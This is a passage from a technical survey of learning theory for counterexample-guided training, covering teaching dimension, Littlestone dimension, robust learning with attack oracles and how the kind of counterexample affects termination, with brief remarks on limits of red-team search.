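A guarantee that the loop stops is worth little if it takes too many rounds. For finite hypothesis spaces, Jha and Seshia relate the number of counterexamples to the *teaching dimension*, a measure that Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined for a helpful teacher. The teacher knows the target and reveals inputs with their right answers until only the target fits. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the best teacher needs for the hardest target:

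$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates, $T(c)$ contains every list of examples that only $c$ fits, and $|\tau|$ is the length of the list $\tau$.

Suppose there are five candidate filters for a vocabulary of four words. Four of the filters block one word each, and the fifth blocks nothing. One example showing that the second word is blocked is enough to teach the filter that blocks only that word. The filter that blocks nothing takes four examples, one for each word that gets through, because each example rules out only one other filter. The teaching dimension is therefore 4. This is the highest possible value for five candidates, since a teacher never needs more than one example for each wrong candidate. Without the filter that blocks nothing, the teaching dimension would be 1.

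A larger space of candidates can take fewer examples to teach. A 20-by-20 grid contains 44,100 rectangles, but Goldman and Kearns show that six examples are enough to identify any one of them: two opposite corners and up to four points just outside the edges.

Jha and Seshia state that no counterexample loop can finish with fewer examples than the teaching dimension. They argue that a shorter list would itself be a shorter way to teach the target. This holds if the examples alone have to single out the target, but not if the learner can also use the verifier's acceptance as information. With the five filters, a learner can begin by proposing the one that blocks nothing. Either the verifier accepts it, or it returns the word that the correct filter blocks, and the learner's next proposal is right. One counterexample is enough, although the teaching dimension is 4. Similarly, in the division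 example at the start, the constants 8, 9 and 10 still fitted all the counterexamples when the verifier accepted 11.

The bound does apply when the verifier is a falsifier, because only examples can then rule out the wrong candidates. For the hardest target, ruling them all out takes at least as many examples as the teaching dimension.

Finding the shortest list is also hard. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest available sets that together cover a collection of objects. Each wrong candidate corresponds to an object, and each input corresponds to the set of candidates it exposes. In the division example, the inputs 3 and 8 cover all 31 wrong constants,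 because 3 exposes every constant up to 10 and 8 exposes every constant from 12 upwards. But the verifier went through the inputs in order and returned 2, 5 and 8.

The loop can still stop despite the NP-hardness, because a longer list of counterexamples also works. Goldman and Kearns also point out that a greedy method, which always picks the input that rules out the most remaining candidates, finds a list within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. But that method needs an explicit list of the candidates, which is infeasible for a neural network.

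### A million weights

Every neural network on a computer has weights of finite precision. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so its hypothesis space is finite. A consistent learner with an exact verifier must therefore stop, either with an accepted network or with a report that no setting of the weights is correct.

The bound is useless in practice because the number of settings has about 4.8 million digits. A loop that had completed a billion rounds every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. Even much smaller networks have too many settings to check one by one. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. With about 76,000 such weights, they had to use sampling to estimate how many settings reached a given accuracy.

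Gradient descent is not a consistent learner, so it may keep returning to rejected networks forever, even in a finite space. Even for a consistent learner, counting candidates gives only a crude limit on the number of rounds. The Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner, gives a tighter limit.

### Does gradient training go from simple to complex?

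Ordering the candidates would give a much better bound than $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ if a correct network came early in the order. Gradient training may already provide something like this ordering, because it seems biased toward simple functions. According to research reviewed in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one.

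Part of the explanation may be that simple functions take up more of the space of weights. In their review of earlier work, Pakman and colleagues consider a learner that guesses weights at random until the network fits the data. If each guess has probability $p$ of producing the target function, the learner needs $1/p$ guesses on average to find it, however many other networks there are. The same reasoning applies to a counterexample loop in which the learner guesses each round until a network fits all the stored counterexamples, then proposes that network. A correct function always fits, so each proposal is correct with probability at least $p$, and the loop takes at most $1/p$ rounds on average. Ranking functions from most to least probable also meets the condition for an Occam learner, because at most $1/p$ functions can have a probability of $p$ or more.

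The size of the weights may also provide an ordering. Developers often train with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered networks that apply the same block repeatedly and have fixed-precision weights. He proved that the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function grows in proportion to $K/\log K$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for that function. Only finitely many functions have programs below a given length, so a learner that always found the smallest weights that fit the counterexamples would be an Occam learner, even with no limit on the size of the network.

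But Musat proved this only for the best possible solution, not that training finds it. Even a slight departure from the ordering can prevent termination. For example, a learner that proposes the numbers from 0 to 6 and then 8, 9, 10 and so on always proposes either the simplest or the second-simplest number that fits, but it never reaches 7. Random guessing avoids this problem because its chance of success in each round never falls below a fixed minimum, but nobody has shown that gradient training has such a minimum.

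Experiments also suggest that gradient training does more than sample the space of weights. Pakman and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent on small sets of images were more accurate on new images than randomly sampled networks that fitted the same data. This advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. With little data, gradient training tends to find different functions from random sampling, so the $1/p$ bound doesn't automatically apply to it. Even with more data, similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods find the same functions.

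The preference for simplicity also depends on the design of the network. *Sometimes less is more* mentions networks with specialised activation functions (the operations applied inside each unit) that tend to learn complex functions instead. Most of the evidence for the preference comes from networks trained from a random start, whereas adversarial training usually continues from the current weights. An Occam learner, by contrast, returns in every round to the simplest candidate that fits.

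Two other objections to simplicity bias matter less for termination. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The networks' preference for simple functions therefore doesn't rule out complex ones, but an Occam learner also moves on to complex candidates when the examples require them. They also argue that whether a single model counts as simple depends on how one encodes it, and that no theorem connects such simplicity with accuracy on new data. That is a serious problem for explaining why networks generalise. For termination, any encoding will do if it leaves finitely many candidates below each one, although the choice affects how long the loop takes.

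Starting with simple functions may even produce more counterexamples. Work reviewed in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that training can prefer a simple rule even when a more complex one has a larger margin (the distance between the data and the boundary where the answer changes). A small margin makes a classifier easier to attack, so the simplest candidates may be the easiest to defeat. On present evidence, gradient training only tends towards simple functions, and a tendency is too weak a premise for the termination proof.

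### The price of a smaller space

A smaller hypothesis space can exclude every correct candidate. If the sketch in the division example allowed only even constants, there would be 16 candidates instead of 32, but the correct constant, 11, would not be among them. The loop would still stop, and the learner would report that there is no solution. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the same risk in statistical learning. With a small class of models, a model's error on new data is likely to be close to its error on the training data, but even the best model in the class may be bad. Restrictions on what a language-model system may do have a similar drawback. Removing a system's access to email prevents it from leaking data by email, but also from answering email.

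Removing candidates that can never be correct can slow the loop down. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, gives the example of a learner that has to identify a secret string of $n$ bits and may propose only sets containing a single string. The verifier can answer each wrong proposal with the proposed string itself, which rules out only that string. This can force the learner to make $2^n - 1$ proposals, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits. If the learner may also propose the empty set, which is never correct here, it can do so first. The only possible counterexample is then the secret string, so the second proposal is correct.

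A designer who doesn't know how large a space to allow can start with a small one and enlarge it whenever the learner runs out of candidates. If each space is finite, only finitely many candidates come before any given one, so the loop stops if some space contains a correct candidate. If none does, the learner keeps moving to larger spaces forever.

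## How many corrections a learner needs against a perfect attacker

One counterexample can rule out many candidates, so a loop may need far fewer rounds than there are candidates. The *halving algorithm* guarantees this. It keeps every candidate that fits the counterexamples so far, and for each input it gives the answer that most of those candidates give. If that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and the learner discards them. If one of $N$ candidates is correct, the learner therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

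For a network with a million 16-bit weights, this lowers the limit from $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ rounds to 16 million corrections. A loop could make 16 million corrections, but nobody can compute a vote among $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ networks. Gradient descent doesn't use such a vote, so the limit of 16 million doesn't apply to it.

The result of the vote need not be one of the candidates. In Angluin's example of the secret string, the vote produces the empty set, and proposing it lets the learner finish after one correction. Most results about the number of corrections assume the learner may propose such combinations.

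### Mistake trees

Halving is not always the best strategy. In the 1980s Nick Littlestone worked out how many mistakes an adversary can force the best learner to make, by describing the adversary's plan as a tree. Each node is an input, with one branch for each of the two possible answers. The adversary presents the input at the top, declares the learner's answer wrong whatever it was, and follows the branch for the other answer to the next input. The plan works if all paths have the same length and, for each path, some candidate fits all the answers along it. The *Littlestone dimension* of a set of candidates is the depth of the deepest such tree.

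Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, with thresholds from 1 to 1,024. Each answers yes to whole numbers up to its threshold and no to larger ones. The adversary first asks about 513. Half the candidates answer yes and half answer no, so 512 remain whichever answer the adversary declares wrong. The next question leaves 256, and after ten mistakes only one candidate is left. An eleventh level would require 2,048 candidates, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 10.

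Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of its initial set of candidates. For each input, it splits the remaining candidates into those that output yes and those that output no, and gives the answer of the group with the higher dimension. Each mistake lowers the remaining candidates' dimension by at least one. If it didn't, both groups would have trees as deep as the deepest tree for the candidates before the split, and joining those trees under the current input would make a deeper one, which is a contradiction.

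A small case shows how the optimal algorithm differs from counting votes. Five spam filters block the word "prize", and each also blocks one other word of its own. Four more filters let "prize" through and differ only on "loan" and "casino", with one filter for each of the four combinations. The halving algorithm blocks "prize" by five votes to four. If that is wrong, the adversary can force a second mistake on "loan" and a third on "casino". The optimal algorithm lets "prize" through. If that is wrong, only the first five filters remain, and a learner that lets every other word through makes at most one more mistake, because that mistake identifies the correct filter. If it is right, the only possible mistakes are on "loan" and "casino". Either way, the optimal algorithm makes at most two mistakes. But it has to compute the dimensions of the two groups, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning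 against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that this can be intractable.

If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever. It asks about 1/2, then about the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on, rejecting the learner's answer each time. After $n$ mistakes the threshold lies in an interval of length $2^{-n}$, which still contains infinitely many possible thresholds, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

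Real thresholds are nevertheless easy to learn from random examples. The difficulty of learning that way depends on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every combination of answers. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels a smaller number no and a larger one yes. After a few hundred random examples, the gap between the highest number labelled yes and the lowest labelled no is usually small, and new random examples seldom fall into it, whereas an attacker looks for examples there.

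### CycleRobust

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, turned this theory into a form of adversarial training. They wanted a method that didn't need a description of the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, the set of all altered versions of an input $x$ that the attacker may use. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) also describes the standard theory's reliance on a fixed type of perturbation as a major drawback, since a learner can't realistically know that type.

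The learner has a *perfect attack oracle* in place of a description. Given a model and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the model labels everything in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ correctly or returns an altered version of the example that the model mislabels. The oracle is an exact verifier that checks one training example at a time. The algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows.

1. Start with the initial model of a learner that has a known limit on its mistakes, such as the standard optimal algorithm.
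2. Send the current model and the next training example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample, store it with the label of the original example, update the model, and move on to the next example.
4. After the last example, start another pass if this one produced any counterexamples.
5. Stop after a pass that produces none.

The learner may need several passes over the data, because correcting the model on one example can introduce errors near another that it had already passed. But if some candidate is robust on all the data, a learner with Littlestone dimension $d$ makes at most $d$ corrections in total. Every pass except the last contains at least one correction, so there are at most $d+1$ passes, and $m$ training examples require at most $m(d+1)$ queries. Montasser and colleagues give $md$, which leaves out the final pass, where no corrections are made.

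The clean pass proves that the model is robust on the training examples. To extend this to new examples, Montasser and colleagues use the fact that the learner changes its model only after a mistake. The final model therefore depends only on the few examples that led to corrections, so the others can serve as a test of it.

With the 1,024 thresholds, 600 training examples are enough for a useful guarantee. We can divide them into 20 blocks of 30. At most ten examples led to corrections, so ten blocks contain all of them, and a run on those ten blocks alone would produce the same model. The other 300 examples had no influence on it. If allowed attacks could defeat a model on more than 5% of new examples, its chance of resisting every allowed attack on all 300 would be at most $0.95^{300}$, or about two in ten million. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten blocks out of 20, so the chance that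 any choice produces such a model and the model resists every allowed attack on the remaining 300 examples is below 4%. Therefore, with probability above 96%, the learner has a model after at most 6,600 queries that resists every allowed attack on at least 95% of new examples.

In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of new examples on which an attack may succeed, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of training examples that CycleRobust needs is then

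$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This proof doesn't cover ordinary adversarial training, because PGD can miss counterexamples and gradient descent has no known limit on its mistakes. Replacing PGD with a perfect oracle is generally intractable, even for simple perturbation sets. When Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had a formal guarantee that adversarially trained models would resist future attacks, even from the attack program used in training.

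The algorithm also needs a candidate that is never wrong. For a finite set of candidates without one, Montasser and colleagues analyse a more forgiving vote, which reduces the weight of each candidate that fails on a counterexample instead of discarding it. Suppose the learner halves the weight each time. Every correction then removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while the best candidate loses weight only when it fails itself. If the best of 1,024 candidates can be fooled in $K$ rounds, the number of corrections $M$ satisfies

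$$1024 \cdot \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{M} \ge \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le 2.41\,(K + 10).$$

An occasional false alarm from the judge can make a consistent learner discard the right answer for good, but it adds only two or three corrections to the number this learner needs.

### Why no learner can avoid the corrections

Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable. Suppose there are $n$ possible thresholds and the clean data contain only two inputs, 1, labeled yes, and $n$, labeled no. The attacker may replace 1 with any number up to a secret threshold, and $n$ with any number above it. A robust model must then use exactly the secret threshold. Even with complete information about the clean data, the learner can find this threshold only through the oracle's answers. This takes at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(n-1)$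 queries, or about five for 1,024 thresholds.

Other sets of candidates can contain inputs and candidates that produce the same pattern of answers as thresholds. An older theorem from mathematical logic guarantees at least $\lfloor \log_2 d \rfloor$ such thresholds in any set with Littlestone dimension $d$. The resulting lower bound on queries is very weak for large finite dimensions. A dimension of one million guarantees only 19 thresholds and therefore about two queries, whereas the best general upper limit allows a million corrections. Montasser and colleagues left open whether every set of candidates needs a number of queries proportional to $d$.

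If a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, it contains arbitrarily many thresholds, and no fixed number of queries is always enough. Together with CycleRobust, this means that a learner with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

### Fewer training examples through voting

The Littlestone dimension limits the number of queries, but the number of training examples need not depend on it. Montasser and colleagues gave a second, more elaborate algorithm for which the number of examples it needed depended only on the VC dimension and the *dual VC dimension*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and candidates swapped. But the number of queries grew exponentially with both. They asked whether a polynomial factor, still multiplied by the Littlestone dimension, could replace the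 exponential one.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows the result in its title using a new method that draws random resamples of the training data, trains a robust model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. CycleRobust can train each model.

The vote matters because a model that is robust on all its training examples can still be fooled by an altered version of a new one. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner that must output a single member of the class fails in this way, however much data it has. But models trained on different resamples tend to be fooled by different inputs. To defeat the vote, the attacker needs one altered input that fools at least half of the models, and Montasser proves that few new examples can be altered in this way. The number of training examples needed grows only in proportion to the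 VC dimension, as in ordinary learning.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reach the same result with a vote among models, each trained on about half of the examples, chosen at random. They also prove the best possible rate when no candidate is perfectly robust. So when the learner knows the perturbation set, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning.

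Voting can still require many calls to the robust trainer. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension $d$, a learner that makes fewer than $2^{d+1}-1$ calls can end up with a bad model, even with unlimited data. For a VC dimension of 10, this threshold is 2,047 calls.

### When the threat model helps

Finite Littlestone dimension is the criterion for having a single limit on queries that works for every perturbation set. The lower-bound proof relies on a perturbation set that ends exactly at the secret threshold. A class of infinite Littlestone dimension may still be easy to learn against a particular, less awkward threat model.

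Suppose the inputs are real numbers from 0 to 1, the right answer changes from no to yes at an unknown cut-off, and the learner knows that 0 is a no and 1 is a yes. All clean inputs, including those two, lie at least 0.05 from the cut-off, and the attacker can move them by at most 0.01, so no attacked input can fall within 0.04 of the cut-off. A learner that always places its threshold midway between the highest known no and the lowest known yes at least halves the gap between them with each correction. The gap can't become shorter than 0.08, so the learner needs at most three corrections, even though the class of all thresholds from 0 to 1 has infinite Littlestone dimension.

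*Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) measures difficulty separately for each pair of hypothesis class and perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that a particular pair can need far fewer examples than the worst case, and they list finding an optimal formula for the number a pair needs as an open problem.

The *perceptron*, an early learning algorithm for linear classifiers, has a similar guarantee in any number of dimensions. It keeps a vector of weights $w$, starting at zero, and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. After a mistake on an input with correct label $y$, which is 1 or −1, it adds $yx$ to $w$. Suppose that no input is longer than $R$ and that some unit vector $v$ classifies every input correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma$, so that $y(v \cdot x) \ge \gamma$. Each correction increases $v \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$. It also increases the squared length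 of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because $w$ was pointing the wrong way for that input. After $M$ corrections,

$$M\gamma \;\le\; v \cdot w \;\le\; \|w\| \;\le\; \sqrt{M}\,R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

Against an attacker, the margin must hold for altered inputs as well as clean ones. If clean inputs have length at most 1 and margin 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.08 can shrink the margin to 0.02 and increase the maximum length to 1.08, which raises the limit to $(1.08/0.02)^2 = 2{,}916$. If the attacker can move inputs by 0.1 or more, the formula gives no limit.

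*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) corrects a mistake in an earlier version, which required a margin only for the clean data. Its example showing the mistake has clean inputs at −1 and 1, a cut-off at 0, and an attacker who can move an input by 1.5. The clean margin is 1, but the attacker can reach both sides of the cut-off and supply counterexamples forever.

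Gourdeau and colleagues also show that limited precision can restore a bound on the number of corrections, even without a margin in the data. The bisecting adversary needs one more binary digit of precision for each question. One way to limit precision is to count a counterexample only if the model and the truth disagree on every point within a distance $\tau$ of it. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension then falls from infinity to $\lfloor \log_2(1/\tau) - 1 \rfloor$, which is 18 when $\tau$ is one millionth.

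For thresholds, halving the permitted distance adds one correction, whereas halving the margin quadruples the perceptron's limit on corrections. The *ellipsoid method* extends bisection to many dimensions. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weight vectors that could still be correct and proposes its centre. A counterexample shows that the correct weights lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the method encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Montasser and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that uses this method to learn robust linear classifiers efficiently from a perfect attack oracle, for a broad range of perturbation sets. How many queries it needs depends on how many bits it takes to write down the numbers involved.

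### Searching less far than the attacker

The perfect attack oracle searches everything the attacker can reach. Gourdeau and colleagues studied what happens when the oracle searches less than that. In a *local equivalence query*, the learner submits a model and a training input, and the oracle checks whether the model is correct everywhere within a chosen distance of that input. If it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample. The model must give each altered input its own correct label, so if a perturbation really turns a 3 into a 5, the model must answer 5, whereas CycleRobust would store the altered input as a 3.

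If the oracle's search radius is smaller than the attacker's, robust learning from arbitrary data is impossible for many classes, including linear classifiers. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, the attacker can flip up to three bits, and the oracle searches up to two flips. The correct rule is either "yes if the first three bits are all 1" or "yes if the first four bits are all 1", and every training input is all zeros. Within two flips of that input, both rules output "no". With three flips the attacker can reach 1110…0, where the rules disagree. The learner cannot determine which rule is correct from any number of examples or queries, so it can only guess, and its expected error is at least one half. The proof relies on data concentrated at a single input. With more varied data, the regions the oracle searches around different examples might together cover what the attacker can reach.

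If the two radii are equal, a learner with enough training data can learn any class with a finite Littlestone dimension. Learning is also fast for rules that require certain bits to have certain values. The learner starts with a rule that requires both a 0 and a 1 in each of the $n$ positions, which no input can satisfy. Every counterexample is then an input that the learner wrongly rejects, and the learner uses it to remove at least one unnecessary requirement. Removing these requirements never makes an example fail after it has passed, so the learner goes through the examples only once. With 500 examples of 20 bits each, it makes at most $500 + 2 \cdot 20 = 540$ queries. A learner that had to recheck all 500 examples after each of 40 corrections would make about 20,000.

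A search radius larger than the attacker's also has a drawback. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes a case in which it sharply increases the number of queries.

Asking for the correct labels of nearby inputs is a poor substitute for counterexamples. For the same rules and uniformly random data, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the amount of data and labels a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. If the attacker can flip 20 bits, a learner with about a million random examples and half a million label requests still has an expected error of more than 5%.

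### Attackers that miss some failures

Montasser and colleagues offer two guarantees for attackers that are not perfect. One applies to a model already in use. Whenever an attack succeeds, the developer sees the altered input, obtains its correct label and updates the model. If some candidate resists every allowed attack and the developer uses the standard optimal algorithm, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. With 1,024 thresholds, attackers succeed at most ten times, however skilled they are and however often they change their methods. But the theorem doesn't limit when those successes happen. After nine, the model may already be correct, or it may fail once more years later. Gold's learner can likewise be right without anyone being able to tell.

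The other guarantee is for developers who want to finish training before release. They run one attack program on a stream of fresh examples, correct the model after each success, and stop after enough consecutive failed attacks. For the 1,024 thresholds, 106 failed attacks in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the same program will succeed on at most 5% of new examples. This takes at most 1,166 attacks, because there are at most ten corrections, and so at most eleven models, each attacked at most 106 times.

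This guarantee requires a stationary attacker. The program may respond to the model it attacks, but it must always use the same rule, so it can't learn from experience. A stronger program might defeat the same model far more often. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee holds for attackers that adapt over time, or for a whole family of attack programs. The 2026 results on voting do not settle this, because they assume a trainer that makes each model robust to every allowed perturbation of its training examples.

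## How the choice of counterexample changes what can be learned

Most of the limits in the previous section hold whichever counterexample the learner receives. A real search is more likely to find some counterexamples than others, because it tries short inputs first, stops at a certain length, or varies existing inputs. This bias affects how many rounds a learner needs, and sometimes whether it can ever settle on a correct candidate.

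### Four kinds of counterexample

Jha and Seshia compared four kinds of verifier, each modelled on a practice in software testing. Their candidates are sets of whole numbers, which stand for the behaviours a program allows. The learner eventually receives every number in the target set. Each time the learner proposes a candidate, the verifier looks for a number in it that is not in the target. The learner succeeds, by Gold's standard, if it eventually settles on a correct candidate.

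- An *arbitrary* counterexample can be any such number.
- A *minimal* counterexample is the smallest one. Engineers prefer short failing inputs because they make an error easier to locate.
- A *constant-bounded* counterexample lies below a fixed limit. Bounded model checking, which searches only executions up to a certain length, works this way.
- A *history-bounded* counterexample is smaller than the largest number the learner has heard so far. This corresponds to testers who alter a correct run of a program, or who simulate a system only for as long as their longest correct run.

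Minimal counterexamples don't enlarge what can be learned compared with arbitrary ones, because the learner can find the minimum itself. Suppose it proposes all even numbers and the verifier returns 40. The learner then submits only the even numbers up to 20. If the verifier finds a counterexample there, the smallest one is at most 20. Otherwise, it is between 22 and 40. The learner can find it with at most five such queries while remembering very little. However, the verifier has to check sets that the learner constructs only for this search. A general-purpose program verifier can do this, but a human red team may not be willing to.

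Minimal counterexamples can still reduce how often a learner must change its mind. In their survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, Jain and Kinber (2007) mention families of sets that a learner can identify from minimal counterexamples with a single change of mind. No fixed number of changes is enough for a learner that instead receives a labelled list of all members and non-members.

### What a size limit hides

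Jha and Seshia use the sets "all numbers above $i$" to show that constant-bounded counterexamples are weaker than arbitrary ones. With arbitrary counterexamples, a learner can start with "all numbers above 0", move up to "all numbers above $c$" whenever the verifier returns $c$, and reach the right set after at most $i$ counterexamples. If the verifier never returns a number above 100, it responds to every proposal the same way whether the target is "above 1,000" or "above 2,000", so the learner can't tell the two apart.

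This argument works only if counterexamples are the learner's only source of information. Jha and Seshia's learner also receives the members of the target, and the smallest member is $i+1$, which reveals $i$. A family that avoids this problem contains the set of all numbers and, for every $i$, the set of all numbers up to $i$. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner first proposes all numbers. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the target must have a largest member, and from then on the learner proposes all numbers up to the largest member it has received.

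With a limit of 100, the verifier never returns a counterexample if the target extends to 100 or beyond, because every number outside the target is then above 100. The learner has only the example numbers it is given. Someone could present the numbers from 0 to 100 until the learner guesses "up to 100", then add 101 until it guesses "up to 101", and so on. The examples would then make up the set of all numbers, but a learner that can identify each of the finite sets would keep changing its guess forever and so fail to identify that set. More memory wouldn't help. History-bounded counterexamples fail on the same family, because every number outside a finite target is larger than every number in it.

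These theorems apply only loosely to limits on perturbation size or prompt length, because they concern infinite families and learners with unlimited time. If the specification covers only perturbations up to $\varepsilon$, limiting the search to $\varepsilon$ excludes no counterexamples. But if users can send longer prompts than the red team tries, two models that differ only on those longer prompts will get the same results on every red-team test. Gourdeau and colleagues found the same problem when the oracle searched up to two bit flips and the attacker could make three.

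### Learners with limited memory

In *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber (2006) studied learners that can't store all the data they receive. Such a learner keeps its current candidate and some further information, and it can settle on an answer only if that information stops growing. Jain and Kinber proved that minimal and arbitrary counterexamples are equally powerful for these learners too. They also proved that history-bounded and arbitrary counterexamples are incomparable, meaning that each lets the learner identify some families that the other doesn't.

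A more restricted verifier can help because the learner can infer something about the examples it has already seen when no counterexample comes back. Suppose target sets contain only powers of two and three times powers of two, and a learner has seen 16, 4 and 24 but has forgotten the 16. It submits the set containing only 9, which is in no target. A history-bounded verifier returns 9, because the learner has seen a larger number. The learner then submits the set containing only 27, and the verifier returns nothing, so every number seen so far is below 27. The learner can test the nine possible members below 27 one at a time. The verifier returns 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12, which leaves 4, 16 and 24. A verifier with arbitrary counterexamples would return both 9 and 27, so the learner wouldn't know where to stop looking.

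In their proof that the two kinds are incomparable, Jha and Seshia apply this trick to a family that mixes finite sets with infinite sets of powers of two. Their example doesn't establish the result, because a learner with arbitrary counterexamples can also learn that family. If the target is finite, the verifier refutes every infinite candidate, and once the learner has ruled out the few infinite sets that could still be the target, it can safely store everything.

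Jain and Kinber prove that a learner with limited memory and arbitrary counterexamples can learn any family for which a single program can decide whether a given number belongs to a given set. The learner must be allowed to propose sets outside the family. It can, for example, keep every candidate for which the verifier finds no counterexample. All members of such a candidate belong to the target, so the learner can discard them and store only a short description of the set. If it later receives a number that the set lacks, it adds more verified sets until their union contains every number received so far.

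So history-bounded counterexamples have an advantage only for families without such a decision program. Neural networks of a fixed design have one, since a computer can run any of them on any input. This theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to restrict a search to variations on old examples.

The advantage disappears when memory is unlimited, because the learner can store every number it has received, work out the history limit itself, and submit only the part of its candidate below that limit. Arbitrary counterexamples are then strictly more powerful than either bounded kind. Jain and Kinber show that late answers can reduce what a learner can learn if its memory is limited, but not if it remembers everything.

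Red-teaming by mutating known prompts resembles a history-bounded search, although Jha and Seshia's testers start from correct behaviour, while red teams often start from attacks that have worked before. A failure that no mutation of the existing prompts can trigger will stay hidden until someone adds a new kind of prompt.

### One point out of a million

Even when every kind of counterexample eventually leads to the right answer, the number of rounds can vary greatly. Suppose the candidates are the $n$ sets $\{1\}, \{2\}, \ldots, \{n\}$. If the learner proposes $\{a\}$ and the target is $\{b\}$, the two sets differ only at $a$ and $b$. A worst-case verifier always returns $a$, which rules out only the set just proposed, so the learner may need $n-1$ proposals, as in Angluin's example of the secret string.

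Braverman and colleagues contrast this with a verifier that picks one of the two points at random. Half the time it returns $b$, and the learner then knows the answer. On average, the learner makes at most two wrong proposals before the right one, regardless of $n$.

As with the secret string, proposing the empty set would force even a hostile verifier to reveal the target. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) proves a general version of this. Its *consistency dimension* is the smallest number $c$ such that the learner may propose any set that, on every choice of $c$ inputs, matches some possible target. If the Littlestone dimension is $d$ and $c$ is at least 2, the learner needs at most $c^d$ proposals.

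For the one-member sets, $d$ is 1. On any $n-1$ points, the empty set matches a possible target, the set containing only the remaining point. So if the learner may not propose the empty set, $c$ is $n$, and the theorem allows up to $n$ proposals. If the learner may propose it, $c$ falls to 2, and two proposals are enough.

Braverman and colleagues give several reasons not to always allow proposals outside the class of possible targets. Developers usually update the parameters of a fixed architecture, and running a vote among many models for every user would take a lot of computation. A vote can also produce a meaningless result. Suppose the target is a ranking of three items and three rankings remain: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. These majority answers form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking.

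### Random counterexamples

Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, studied how much a learner gains if the verifier draws counterexamples at random from a known distribution. In the worst case, a learner that can only propose the $N$ candidates in a class may need a number of proposals proportional to $N$. With random counterexamples, their algorithm needs at most $\log_2 N$ proposals on average, for any finite class. For a million one-member sets, this bound is about 20 proposals, although the argument above shows that three are enough.

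*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) closes this gap by proving that the average number of counterexamples is at most twice the Littlestone dimension, however many candidates there are. For each candidate, the algorithm considers every possible target, calculates how much a random counterexample would lower the dimension on average, and takes the smallest of these values. It then proposes the candidate for which this smallest value is largest. The paper proves that this candidate always guarantees an average drop of at least one half.

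Braverman and colleagues found a shorter proof. For any input, at most one answer, the *preserving* answer, can leave the dimension of the remaining candidates unchanged. This follows from the same argument about joining trees that applies to the standard optimal algorithm. The learner proposes the candidate that gives the preserving answer most often on random inputs.

The proposal and the target give the preserving answer equally often on inputs where they agree. Since the proposal has the highest total, it must give that answer at least as often as the target on inputs where they disagree. They can't both give it on such an input, so the target gives it there at most half the time. A random counterexample therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least one half.

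### Symmetric generators

Counterexamples don't have to be random for this kind of argument to work. Braverman and colleagues call a source of counterexamples *symmetric* if swapping the proposal and the target would make no difference to what it returns:

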